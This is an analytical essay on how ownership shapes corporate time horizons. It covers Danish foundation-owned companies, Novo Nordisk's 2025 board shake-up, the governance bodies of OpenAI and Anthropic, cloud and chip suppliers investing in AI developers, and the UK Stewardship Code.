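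A foundation has no owners, so nobody can demand a dividend or insist on selling the company to a rival. Many charters also require the foundation to keep a majority stake in the company. Most foundation boards choose their own successors, and outsiders can hardly ever remove them. In a Danish sample, directors received an average fee of about $13,000 a year, which didn't depend on profits.

A family trust can also last for generations, but it holds shares for relatives who may want cash or quarrel with each other. A state owner answers to ministers, whose aims can change at the next election. A public benefit corporation is a type of company rather than a type of owner, and it can have ordinary shareholders who want their money back quickly. A foundation can also control a public benefit corporation, as one does at OpenAI.

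### How Danish foundation-owned companies behave

Hansmann and Thomsen cite several studies that found foundation-owned companies about as profitable as comparable companies, with steadier earnings. Economists would normally expect them to do badly, since the people in charge can't be fired and gain nothing from higher profits. These companies also seem to grow more slowly than listed companies with ordinary investors.

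*Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) tested whether foundation ownership also lengthens a company's time horizon. The study followed 394 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2012 and compared them with tens of thousands of other companies.

| | Foundation-owned | Other companies | Compared with family firms alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
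| Chance of surviving beyond 40 years | 30% | 10% | Also higher |
| Closed or absorbed by another company | 1.5% | 2.8% | No clear difference |
| Assets paid for with owners' money rather than debt | 52% | 42% | About 6 percentage points higher |
| Score for long-term behaviour, from 0 to 1 | 0.48 | 0.46 | Slightly higher |

The last column adjusts for size and profitability in every row except the first.

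The lower debt of foundation-owned companies is the difference most useful to outsiders. After paying its other debts, an average foundation-owned company with $100 million in assets would have $52 million left for people it had harmed, while an average ordinary company with the same assets would have $42 million. Shareholders of a company with less debt also have less to gain from taking risks at the lenders' expense.

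The score for long-term behaviour combines nine accounting measures, including investment, job cuts and the length of loans. Foundation-owned companies scored higher mainly on the finance measures. On investment, they scored higher than companies in general but lower than other large companies. The data covered research spending poorly, so this is weak evidence either way.

Managers also left foundation-owned companies less often, with about seven fewer departures a year per 100 companies after adjusting for the number of managers at each. After a year of losses, though, this difference disappeared and foundation-owned companies lost more managers than family firms did, so foundations seem to be patient with managers only while the company is making money.

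### Why the survivors may mislead

A founder is more likely to create a foundation for a thriving company than for a failing one. Thomsen and colleagues note that a typical founder might do so 30 years after starting the business. Companies that failed in their first decades therefore never became foundation-owned, which biases the survival figures for the first 40 years in favor of foundation-owned companies.

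The researchers partly addressed this by looking only at companies that had reached age 30. By age 60, about 80% of the ordinary companies had disappeared, compared with 30% of the foundation-owned ones. But a company can also disappear because a larger one buys it, perhaps at a high price. Foundations usually refuse to sell, so their companies would last longer by this measure even if they were no better managed.

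The profit comparisons have a similar problem. Foreign companies often buy successful Danish companies and take them off the stock exchange, which removes them from the group compared with foundation-owned companies and may make foundations look better than they are. But most of the foundations had owned their companies for decades, and a founder's good management seems unlikely to have hidden bad ownership for so long.

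Some foundations that control companies weren't set up by a successful founder. In Denmark, a 1988 law let savings banks, which had been cooperatives, become companies controlled by foundations. Hansmann and Thomsen report that only six of the 17 that converted survived to 2009. Some failed in the financial crisis after taking excessive risks, and critics partly blamed poor monitoring by the foundations' directors. Banking is risky, and many banks with other owners failed too. Still, these foundations were hard to remove or buy out, and that didn't stop some of their banks from risking too much.

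The researchers' funding is another reason for some caution. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues disclosed in *Corrigendum* (2019) that nine industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, had helped pay for the project behind the main study. The Carlsberg Foundation's *Long-Term Ownership and Value Creation in Enterprise Foundations* (2020) records a later grant to Thomsen of about a million kroner. These grants don't make the results wrong, but an independently funded replication would be welcome.

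### Keeping a distance from the company

Some Danish foundations are hardly separate from their companies. The same people sit on both boards, and the foundation has no office of its own. Others are run by different people in a different building. Hansmann and Thomsen studied 110 companies to see whether the degree of separation matters. They gave each company up to five points for features that should help the foundation's directors judge it objectively, such as few shared directors, separate offices and outside shareholders.

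Each extra point was associated with a return on assets about 1.1 percentage points higher, compared with an average of 5%. Companies with no more than two directors on the foundation's board earned 6.4%, and the rest earned 3.8%. Companies with a little overlap did better than those with none, probably because someone has to keep the foundation informed.

Profitable companies may find it easier to pay for separate offices and attract outside directors. Hansmann and Thomsen checked this and found that scores from 1998 predicted profits five to ten years later, whereas profits in 1998 didn't predict a higher score. But when they compared each company with itself over time, they found no clear effect. Companies rarely changed their arrangements during the study, so that test could easily have missed an effect.

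More distant foundations also replaced chief executives more often, especially when profits were low. A director who works closely with the chief executive may find it harder to see or say that the executive is failing. Distance might also help a foundation notice that a company was taking dangerous risks. However, the study measured only profits, and a foundation that is less attached to its company could also push it harder to make money.

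### Novo Nordisk in 2025

Novo Nordisk makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy, which helped make it, briefly, Europe's most valuable company. Its American rival Eli Lilly then overtook it. By 21 October 2025, Novo's shares had fallen 56% in a year (Hipwell and Parker, 2025, *Novo chairman to step down in board rift over pace of change*). The company had already replaced its chief executive, and the new one planned to cut about 9,000 jobs, 11% of the workforce.

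Novo Nordisk's board proposed to add some new directors while keeping others for continuity. The foundation wanted a larger change immediately. Chairman Helge Lund left, along with the vice chairman and five independent directors. Lars Rebien Sørensen, who chaired the foundation and had once been the company's chief executive, became its chairman too. He said the disagreement was about "speed and scope", and told analysts that the board had been too slow to recognise changes in the American market.

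One reading is that the foundation behaved as a patient owner should. It didn't sell its controlling stake when the share price collapsed, and it used its votes to replace directors who, in its view, had let a strong company fall behind. Patient shareholders are supposed to monitor managers and intervene if the company declines. The Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) also said that Sørensen would stay for only two or three years and find a successor to lead the company into the 2030s.

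The other reading is that the foundation panicked like any other large shareholder. It refused to wait for the annual meeting in March, about five months away. An HSBC analyst quoted by Fick and Gronholt-Pedersen likened it to an activist investor, the kind that buys into a company to force quick changes. Kongskov (2026) reports in *Carlsberg-ejers forperson om Rebiens træk* that Majken Schultz, the head of the Carlsberg Foundation, said she would never do what Sørensen had done, and that the affair had confirmed her foundation's wish to go in the opposite direction.

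Outside shareholders had mixed views. The new board received more than 90% of the votes in November, Virginia Business reports, but most of those votes belonged to the foundation. Norway's sovereign wealth fund abstained when Sørensen first stood for election. *Norwegens Staatsfonds enthält sich bei Wiederwahl von Novo-Chairman* (Chopping, 2026) reports that the fund planned to abstain again in March because of concerns about protecting shareholders.

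The first reading seems a little stronger, because Novo Nordisk had fallen behind a competitor and not just dropped slightly on the stock market. An owner that intends to keep its shares for a century can still lose patience with the people running the company. The Danish figures on managers leaving after losses show the same thing across many companies. But the foundation made one man chairman of both the foundation and the company, and so gave up much of the distance that Hansmann and Thomsen associate with good results. Sørensen has promised to restore that distance when he leaves.

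It is too early to say whether the change worked. Novo Nordisk forecast in February 2026 that its sales would fall by 5% that year, mainly because of lower American prices. BioSpace's *Novo Holdings’ Assets Fell 34% in 2025 As Its Namesake Drugmaker Struggled* (2026) reports that the assets of the foundation's investment company fell by 34% in 2025, to €93 billion. The foundation is nearly the opposite of a universal owner, because its fortune depends so heavily on one company that it has a strong financial reason to put that company's interests before those of the wider economy.

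### What foundations are patient for

Hansmann and Thomsen quote the charter of the Hempel Foundation as typical. The foundation's first purpose is to secure the continuation and development of its companies, and it gives money to good causes only to the extent that it has fulfilled that purpose.

A foundation strongly attached to its company's survival could be more willing to pay for protection against catastrophe. In the earlier worked example, patient owners would have paid for the $10 billion safety measure if their company had been worth about $3.4 trillion instead of $1 trillion. A foundation would therefore also pay if it cared about the company's survival more than three times as much as the market price implied. But this applies only to disasters that would ruin the company. If a product harms strangers without threatening the company, the foundation's first purpose, keeping the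 company alive, gives it no reason to prevent the harm.

Many foundations help outsiders a great deal by giving money away. Danish industrial foundations gave 18.1 billion kroner to charitable purposes in 2023, more than half of it for research and innovation, according to Invest in Denmark's *Industrial Foundations*. But these donations don't make the companies' products any safer. For example, the Carlsberg Foundation can fund excellent science with the profits from beer, but that doesn't stop drunk drivers from hurting people.

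There is little evidence on whether these companies treat outsiders better. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023), a review of research from several countries, calls foundation ownership a "socially responsive" model. Slides from the Center for Corporate Governance in Copenhagen list a finding that foundation-owned companies have better reputations. A good reputation may come from generous gifts as well as good behaviour, and it can't reflect dangers the public doesn't know about.

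The evidence on workers is mixed. *Foundation owned firms* (Draheim and Franke, 2017) found that German foundation-owned companies rely more on labour than similar companies do. The foundation-owned companies may be protecting jobs, or they may just be less efficient. Thomsen and colleagues scored companies' treatment of employees, including changes in pay and staff numbers, and found no significant difference between foundation-owned companies and others. None of these studies measured accidents or pollution, which would be a better guide to how a foundation might handle dangerous technology.

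### OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation received about 26% of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. The percentage has probably fallen since, because OpenAI has sold more shares. The foundation also has the right to appoint and remove the company's directors, which doesn't depend on the size of its stake.

The foundation also received a warrant, which will give it more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. That is a very long time by the standards of executive pay. But the price would have to rise by about 17% a year, and the foundation would get nothing from the warrant if the company were safe but its share price rose at half that rate. The foundation's directors wouldn't receive the money themselves, so they may care about it less than an executive would about a moonshot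 award.

The charitable plans of OpenAI's foundation could even shorten its horizon. It has promised to spend $25 billion on health and on protecting society from the risks of AI. Novo Nordisk's foundation can pay for its grants partly from dividends, but OpenAI loses money, so its foundation will probably have to sell shares to raise that much. That gives it a reason to want a high share price within the next few years. Hansmann and Thomsen expected a commitment to charity to make foundations more interested in profits, but they found at most weak evidence that it does.

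OpenAI's foundation and company also began with very little distance between them, because nearly all the foundation's directors sat on the company's board. OpenAI would get no point for separate boards on Hansmann and Thomsen's measure. A director who has approved a release as a member of the company's board is unlikely to stop it as a member of the foundation's.

Some of the powers of OpenAI's foundation could make the company consider harm to outsiders even if the foundation thought only six months ahead. Under commitments to Delaware's attorney general, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. A committee of the foundation can also halt a release. These rules could make OpenAI safer if the directors were willing to enforce them.

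Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has a similar power to choose directors, though only a majority of them, and it has no economic interest in the company. In the worked example, a foundation that owned 26% of the $1 trillion company would bear $2.6 billion of the cost of the $10 billion safety measure. At a 3% discount rate, the lower risk of losing its shares would be worth only about $0.8 billion, leaving it about $1.8 billion less to spend on medical research. The trust would neither pay nor save anything, so its trustees could decide entirely on the basis of the harm to other people.

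Having no stake could also make the trustees careless about whether Anthropic succeeds. The Danish results are fairly reassuring, because foundation directors have no personal stake either and their companies do about as well as others. Bosch has worked for decades with one body holding its votes and another holding its wealth. But Hansmann and Thomsen think foundation directors do well partly because they come to see themselves as the founder's heirs and the company's true owners. Anthropic's founders are still at the company and hold a majority of the general vote, so its trustees may not feel that the company is theirs to protect.

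OpenAI and Anthropic lack the financial independence that lets Danish foundations be patient, because both still need large sums from outside investors. Thomsen and colleagues point out that foundation ownership suits companies that can pay for much of their own growth, since a foundation can't easily put in more money and doesn't want to dilute its control. OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust can replace directors but can't provide the money the companies need, so any directors they choose will still have to satisfy outside investors.

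## Cloud and chip companies as investors in AI developers

Many of the outside investors in Anthropic and OpenAI also sell to them. A strategic investor buys a stake partly to help its own business, which in AI is usually making chips or providing cloud services (renting out computers over the internet). Amazon and Google do both, and each owns more of Anthropic than its seven co-founders combined. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports stakes after the listing of 14.6% for Amazon and 13.4% for Google, based on the final prospectus.

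Companies like these can wait for a return on their investment. Amazon makes large profits elsewhere and, unlike a venture fund, has no fixed end date. It also earns money from Anthropic regardless of its share price, by renting it computers and selling access to Claude to its own cloud customers. The cloud companies kept about 16 cents of every dollar from sales of Claude access in 2025, according to a Reuters analysis in Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

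Cloud and chip companies could still lose patience. Amazon reported $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains from Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026, mostly because Anthropic's valuation had risen (Fortune, 2026). A fall in that valuation would hurt Amazon's results just as visibly, and Amazon's shareholders may be less patient than the company. A new chief executive may also drop a predecessor's investments. Jensen Huang, who ran the chip company Nvidia, resigned suddenly in November, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share*.

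### Do corporate investors tolerate failure?

Large companies have bought stakes in start-ups for decades, a practice known as corporate venture capital. Thomas Chemmanur, Elena Loutskina and Xuan Tian compared start-ups that had a corporate backer with those backed only by independent venture funds. The corporate-backed start-ups were younger, riskier and less profitable, but they did better on patents.

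The researchers offer two explanations. Corporate investors often understand a start-up's technology because their own businesses use something similar. Corporate investors also seem to tolerate failure better than independent funds do, which gives start-ups more time for experiments that may not work.

Corporate investors may have picked start-ups that were already more inventive. The researchers matched similar companies and looked at changes over time, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The study is reasonable evidence that corporate money can lengthen a young company's time horizon. But patents measure invention, and an investor who tolerates failed experiments may also tolerate reckless ones. Also, none of those start-ups can have had an obligation to its investor close to the $110 billion that Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon.

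### When the supplier gets its money back

Suppose a supplier invests $10 billion in a developer, and the developer spends all of it on the supplier's chips, which cost $4 billion to make. The table compares the supplier with an ordinary investor who buys the same shares.

| | Ordinary investor | Supplier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pays for the shares | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Receives for chips | Nothing | $10 billion |
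| Spends on making the chips | Nothing | $4 billion |
| Net cost of the shares | $10 billion | $4 billion |

If the shares lose half their value, the ordinary investor loses $5 billion, while the supplier is still $1 billion ahead. The supplier can therefore wait through years of disappointing results.

The supplier will be less calm if the developer buys fewer chips. Suppose the developer considers spending $2 billion of the money on safety researchers instead of chips, which would raise the value of the $10 billion stake by 5%. The ordinary investor would gain $500 million and approve. The supplier would gain the same amount on its stake but lose $1.2 billion of profit on chips. It can therefore be willing to wait for the developer to make a profit and still want it to grow quickly.

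The supplier is impatient because it wants to sell chips, and it would want that even if it owned no shares. Its shares give it a $500 million reason to approve of the researchers, but in this example that is too little to outweigh its interest in selling chips. The example also assumes that nobody else wants the chips. If other customers are waiting to buy them, the supplier loses nothing and sides with the ordinary investor.

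Anthropic says customers currently want more computing than it has, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The conflict would become serious in a glut of computing, when suppliers most need their existing customers to keep buying.

Real deals resemble the example, though the sums don't match so neatly. Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025) reports that in November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. People call such arrangements circular financing, and they worry that a supplier's sales look like independent demand when the supplier has paid for some of them itself.

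However, circular money can explain only a small part of Anthropic's spending. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* puts the company's computing commitments at $895.4 billion through 2045, and its suppliers' $26 billion of share purchases at the listing come to about 3% of that. Customers and other investors will have to provide most of the rest.

### Lucent and Winstar

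Lucent, an American maker of telephone equipment, lent heavily to its customers in the late 1990s so they could buy its equipment. In 1998 it agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a young company that was building a wireless network. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001. A court later found that Lucent had used its power as a lender to make Winstar buy equipment it didn't need, so Lucent could report higher revenue. The court ordered Lucent to return about $188 million it had received shortly before the bankruptcy.

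Lucent's loans to its customer were meant to last for years, but Lucent was under pressure to meet quarterly targets and passed that pressure on to the customer. A strategic investor can pass on short-term pressure in the same way, even if it never plans to sell its stake.

Anthropic is in a much stronger position than Winstar was. UA.News reports that it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available bank credit on 30 September, before it sold any shares to the public. Stephanie Aliaga, a strategist at JPMorgan Chase, argued that AI companies had more capital behind them and a clearer way to earn money than their dot-com predecessors, though she still saw cause for concern (Observer, *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI’s Chip Alliances*, 2025). There is no public evidence that a supplier has made Anthropic buy computing it didn't want.

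In a January 2025 report, staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American competition regulator, examined three partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. They found that the developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their investor's cloud services. The cloud companies also obtained rights to a share of revenue or profits, and varying rights to be consulted or to exercise some control.

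The FTC staff warned that such terms could make it expensive for a developer to change supplier and could give the cloud company sensitive information about a competitor. Their concern was competition, so they didn't examine whether the money made developers more careful. But a developer that can't easily change supplier will also find it hard to refuse a supplier that wants it to grow faster.

### The $26 billion share sale

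Seven companies bought Anthropic shares in a private placement, a sale to chosen investors, alongside the public offering and at the same price. Together they bought 2.37% of the company, based on the final amounts Cape Fear Advisors lists.

| Buyer | Amount | What it supplies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | $10 billion | Cloud services and chips |
| Nvidia | $10 billion | Chips |
| AMD | $2.5 billion | Chips |
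| Broadcom | $1 billion | Chips on a five-year lease, for about $125.2 billion |
| Micron | $1 billion | Memory chips |
| Microsoft | $1 billion | Cloud services, for at least $47.2 billion through June 2033 |
| TSMC Partners | $500 million | Its parent company manufactures chips for others |

On balance the sale probably lengthened Anthropic's horizon, because it replaced conditional money with cash. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, explains that Google's $10 billion counted towards money it had already promised conditionally. AMD had promised up to $5 billion as its chips reached delivery and deployment milestones, and its purchase covered half of that. Anthropic no longer has to meet any conditions to get this $12.5 billion. Because Google and AMD had already promised the money, the sale raised less new money than the headline figure, especially as Nvidia had also agreed in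 2025 to invest up to $10 billion.

Cape Fear Advisors reports that the new shares held by the seven investors in the placement carry no lock-up, though securities law restricts resale for a time. Amazon, which wasn't part of the placement, must hold its stock for six months to a year, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*.

All the placement shares are non-voting Class N shares. Anthropic explains that a Class N share generally becomes an ordinary Class A share when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. This is the reverse of tenure voting. A trader who bought Google's shares would get a vote the same day, even if Google had held them for twenty years without one. The founders keep their majority whether or not the shares are sold.

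Suppliers without voting rights also can't use shareholder meetings to demand that Anthropic buy more from them. They can't demand more caution either, so the lack of a vote doesn't by itself lengthen or shorten Anthropic's time horizon.

### Amazon's notes and Google's targets

Amazon bought much of its stake as convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. It lent $6.2 billion through notes that convert into about 1.84 billion shares, or roughly $3.37 per share. At the offering price, those shares were worth $152.8 billion.

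Amazon can't convert all its Anthropic notes into shares at once because of a 12% limit on its ownership, which it has chosen not to waive. It can still own 14.6% of the existing shares, presumably because the limit is measured against a wider count that includes shares Anthropic has yet to issue. The remaining notes, which cover about 1.55 billion shares, will convert at the end of each quarter as far as the limit allows. Anthropic must repay in cash any notes that haven't converted when they fall due.

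The limit gives Amazon a longer investment horizon, since it can't sell shares it hasn't received. Amazon is also a creditor for now, but that gives it little reason to be cautious. The remaining notes represent about $5.2 billion of debt and $128 billion of potential shares, so Amazon has far more to gain from growth than from repayment.

Anthropic's other terms with Amazon reward scale. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* describes a credit line of up to $15 billion, which opens in $5 billion portions as computing capacity reaches agreed milestones. Anthropic must also spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services by April 2036 and pay for any shortfall. Anthropic can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaks the contract.

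A ten-year purchase agreement makes slowing down expensive, even though it looks like a long-term commitment. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX, a direct rival, is more flexible. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity through May 2029, and either company can leave on 90 days' notice. Anthropic could therefore give up the capacity for less than $4 billion, but SpaceX could take it away just as quickly.

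Fixed commitments make some kinds of slowdown more expensive than others. Tom's Hardware calculates that serving customers took less than a third of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2026, and most of the rest went on training, research and internal use. If Anthropic paused the training of a dangerous model, it could use some of the spare computers to serve customers who are already waiting. If it withdrew a model from sale, it would lose revenue and still owe rent on the computers.

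Google's funding depends more directly on revenue. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google could make up to $30 billion of funding conditional on revenue targets. By the listing, $20 billion of conditional funding was left, and Google's share purchase reduced that to $10 billion.

Revenue targets push a developer to focus on the short term. If Anthropic missed a target because it delayed a model by three months for extra tests, it could lose access to billions of dollars when its sales were already weak. This risk has been smaller since the listing, because Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the share sales.

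### Paying Broadcom's rent with debt

Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes as payment for about a third of the rent on the chips it leases to Anthropic. The notes normally carry 9% interest a year, which Anthropic adds to the debt each quarter instead of paying. At that rate, $1 billion of notes would grow to about $1.56 billion of debt after five years.

This arrangement gives Anthropic time, because developers order computers long before the revenue from them arrives. A company that can postpone its rent has less need to rush out a model to cover it. But the terms get worse if Anthropic misses revenue conditions in the contract. The rate on new notes then rises to 13%, so $1 billion would grow to about $1.90 billion in five years. UA.News adds that Broadcom could convert the notes at 85% of the market price, so $1 billion of debt would buy it about $1.18 billion of shares,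 at other shareholders' expense.

The notes therefore help Anthropic plan further ahead while sales are growing, but shorten its horizon once sales disappoint. Business Standard's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips* reports that some defaults could also make much of the rent due at once and restrict Anthropic's use of the notes to pay it. Managers facing that prospect would have a strong reason to release whatever they could sell. Anthropic didn't expect to issue any notes before the listing, and with so much new cash it may not need them soon.

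Broadcom has a financial interest in Anthropic's survival. In a $63 billion deal announced in October, banks and the investment firm Blackstone are financing a new company that will buy Broadcom's equipment and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom must make up the difference between 72.5% of the outstanding amount and the equipment's sale price. For example, if $40 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $9 billion. Its maximum loss is about $43 billion.

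Like a lender, Broadcom therefore has a reason to dislike gambles that could ruin Anthropic, but not to prevent harm that falls only on outsiders.

### Owners first or sellers first

The suppliers differ greatly in how much of Anthropic they own compared with how much computing they sell to it. The table considers a safety decision that raises Anthropic's share price by 1% but makes it buy 1% less computing than it has promised to. It uses the offering price and ignores notes that haven't converted. The figure for Google's sales comes from an earlier draft of the prospectus, which Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* describes.

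| Supplier | Gain on its shares | Sales lost over the whole contract |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | $1.6 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Google | $1.5 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Broadcom | $10 million | $1.25 billion |

Amazon and Google would gain from this decision, especially since only part of each lost sale is profit. Broadcom would lose heavily unless it could lease the chips to someone else. The simple account, in which invested money comes back as revenue, therefore describes Broadcom's position well. Amazon and Google now have more in common with ordinary large shareholders, and will push for scale mainly when they think it will raise the developer's share price.

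Google also competes with Anthropic through its Gemini models. If Anthropic delayed a release out of caution, some of its customers would probably move to Gemini, so Google might accept the delay more easily than other shareholders would. This wouldn't make Google more careful with its own models.

### Microsoft and Nvidia at OpenAI

In the restructuring that gave OpenAI's foundation its stake, Microsoft received about 27% of the company, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. New share sales have probably diluted Microsoft's stake too. Owning a stake gives Microsoft a reason to be patient, while selling cloud services gives it a reason to want OpenAI to operate at a larger scale. Amazon has the same two incentives with Anthropic.

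Nvidia said in September 2025 that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed ten gigawatts of computers built on Nvidia's chips. Under that plan, a safety review that delayed a data centre would also have delayed Nvidia's payments to OpenAI. In February 2026 Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion instead, as part of a larger funding round. Buying shares outright puts less pressure on OpenAI to build quickly, but Nvidia still earns more when OpenAI uses more of its chips.

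### Using supply to require safety

Published accounts of Anthropic's contracts describe conditions on capacity, deliveries, rent and revenue, but none on safety. The visible terms do not let a supplier withhold chips or cash because a model failed a safety test. Anthropic blacked out large parts of the contracts, including the revenue targets tied to Google's money, so a safety condition could be hidden there.

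Suppliers could ask for such a right. Anthropic could manage without Google's remaining $10 billion, so a threat to withhold cash no longer carries much weight, but it would struggle to replace the computing capacity. Asianet Newsable reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft have already been unwilling to provide all the capacity Anthropic wants, partly because they increasingly see it as a competitor. The three companies could also refuse to offer a model until outsiders had tested it. That would put pressure on Anthropic because about 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came through their cloud services, according to NDTV Profit.

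Suppose a supplier will deliver $5 billion of chips only after independent evaluators finish testing the developer's latest model. While chips are scarce, this condition costs the supplier almost nothing, because it can sell the chips to another buyer if the tests run late. But that buyer may be a rival developer that does less testing. The condition would work much better if every large supplier, or a company that all of them depend on, imposed it. TSMC manufactures chips for many of these suppliers, and its board has approved investments of up to $500 million each in Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Financial Express.

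Suppliers have a financial reason to worry about accidents anywhere in the AI industry, mainly because accidents could reduce their sales. Broadcom expects about $115 billion of revenue from AI chips in its 2027 financial year. If a disaster at any developer led governments to stop new data centres, Broadcom could lose a year of those sales. In that case, lowering the probability of such a disaster by one percentage point would save it about $1.15 billion of expected revenue, more than it paid for its Anthropic shares. For the same reason, it would oppose a precaution that itself stopped new data centres.

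Competition law makes joint action difficult. If Amazon, Google and Nvidia agreed to withhold chips from developers that failed a test, regulators might treat the agreement as an illegal boycott, and Amazon and Google would be cutting off competitors. A supplier could act alone with less legal risk, particularly if independent evaluators set the test and the supplier applied it to its own models too.

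## Shareholder engagement and stewardship codes

An ordinary shareholder has much less leverage over an AI developer than a cloud or chip company, which can refuse to deliver what the developer needs. The developer already has the shareholder's money, or never received it if she bought her shares from another investor. She can talk to the managers, vote, or sell. Investors call the talks engagement, and use stewardship as the wider term for influencing a company through talks and votes. A patient investor needs talks and votes more than most, because managers can't tell what she wants from the fact that she has held her shares for twenty years.

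### Five ways to press a company

A pension fund might want an AI developer to let outside evaluators finish testing each model before release. The table lists the tools the fund could use, from mildest to most forceful.

| Tool | What the fund does | How the company can resist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private talks | Asks a director to adopt the rule | Agree politely and change nothing |
| Public letter | Publishes the request, perhaps with other investors | Wait for attention to fade |
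| Shareholder proposal | Puts the request to a vote at the annual meeting | Ignore the result, since such votes are usually only advisory in the United States |
| Vote against directors | Opposes the directors who refused | Re-elect them with the founders' votes |
| Sale | Sells its shares | Carry on, if others buy them at a similar price |

Funds usually start with private talks, which cost little and let managers give way without embarrassment. But a private warning from the largest shareholder may frighten a board more than a formal proposal from someone with a few hundred shares.

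A fund that sells its shares in an AI developer loses its influence and may hand the shares to someone who cares less about safety. *Does Socially Responsible Investing Change Firm Behavior?* (Heath, Macciocchi and colleagues, 2023) cites research suggesting that socially responsible funds have too little effect on companies' cost of raising money to change what they invest in. It also cites a theory by Edmans and two co-authors that funds should reward companies that have taken steps to improve by keeping their shares, instead of just avoiding the bad ones. Index funds can't choose companies this way, but other funds could apply the theory to AI by buying shares only in developers that accept outside testing and telling the others why they were left out.

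### What the British code asks of investors

A stewardship code is a set of principles that investors volunteer to follow and report on. Britain's Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which oversees company reporting and audits, published the first UK Stewardship Code in 2010, after a review of how banks had been run before the financial crisis. *The Stewardship Code and Shareholder Engagement* (Cheffins and Reddy, 2026) describes the FRC's three revisions of the code since then.

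| Version | Principles for investors | Main features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | 7 | Better talks between investors and companies, to improve long-term returns |
| 2012 | 7 | Few changes |
| 2020 | 12 | Mostly about matters other than engagement; detailed reports on outcomes |
| 2026 | 6 | Two principles directly about influencing companies; much less on outcomes |

Under the FRC's *The UK Stewardship Code 2026* (2025), in force since January, investors describe their policies every four years and their activities every year. They explain how they chose the issues they raised with companies, what methods they used, and whether they pressed harder when a company refused. For listed shares, they also publish their voting records and explain some of their votes. Pension funds must state the time horizon that suits their members.

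The code sets no length for that horizon and no rules on how to vote. Investors can choose their own approach as long as they explain it. Nearly 300 organisations managing about £50 trillion had signed up by June 2025, according to FRC (2025).

The 2026 version also defines stewardship more narrowly. The 2020 definition included long-term value for investors' clients and the "sustainable benefits for the economy, the environment and society" that would follow from it. The new definition includes only "long-term sustainable value for clients and beneficiaries". The introduction still mentions the economy, the environment and society, but as things those clients depend on.

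Grogan-Fenn (2025) reports in *Definition Downgrade* that some investors and campaigners objected to the cut. ShareSoc, a British society for individual shareholders, welcomed it. In a piece titled *2026 FRC Stewardship Code*, ShareSoc argues that investors will still consider social and environmental problems that threaten returns.

The change may be more in wording than in substance. Savva points out in *Plus Ça Change, Plus c'est la Même Chose* that regulators already regarded the wider benefits in the 2020 definition as an indirect result of earning sustainable returns for clients. The 2026 version makes it clearer that investors should consider society because it affects their clients' money, not as an end in itself. The code asks investors to look further ahead, but harm to outsiders counts only if some of it also affects the clients.

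Under the code's second principle, investors should respond to risks that they can't avoid by diversifying, which surely include an AI catastrophe. A pension fund that is a universal owner, with holdings across the whole market, could cite this principle when pressing a developer to take precautions that reduce the developer's own profits. But the fund could just as easily report on climate change and never mention AI, because investors decide which of these risks to work on.

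Savva also doubts that all clients want the same thing. A client who retires next year may prefer a company to pay out its cash now, while one who has just started saving would rather it spent the money on safety. The code treats both as wanting long-term value.

### Has the code made investors more active?

Sir John Kingman's 2018 report for the British government, *Independent Review of the Financial Reporting Council*, explains that the FRC started sorting signatories to its Stewardship Code into tiers in 2016 to encourage better stewardship. Only 40 reached the top tier at first, but by the time of the review 200 of the 278 signatories were in it.

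They did this by expanding their policy statements. Kingman found that the FRC mostly checked what investors wrote, not whether they had influenced any company. He recommended that a new version of the code focus on results, and wrote that the government should seriously consider abolishing the code if it remained "simply a driver of boilerplate reporting". The Long-Term Stock Exchange's published policies have much the same weakness.

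The 2020 version tried to follow his advice by requiring investors to report outcomes in detail. Cheffins and Reddy say the evidence on it is fragmentary, but they see no meaningful improvement in engagement. Investors also complained about the paperwork. The FRC gave up trying to develop a measure of stewardship's effectiveness, according to Board Agenda's *Call to reduce burden of UK Stewardship Code* (2024). The FRC then cut the code back while the government was pressing regulators to promote growth.

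Cheffins and Reddy conclude that the stewardship code failed in both its short and long versions, and that a return to a short one will fail too. They think most institutional investors have too little to gain from getting involved in the companies they own, and that rewording the code cannot change this.

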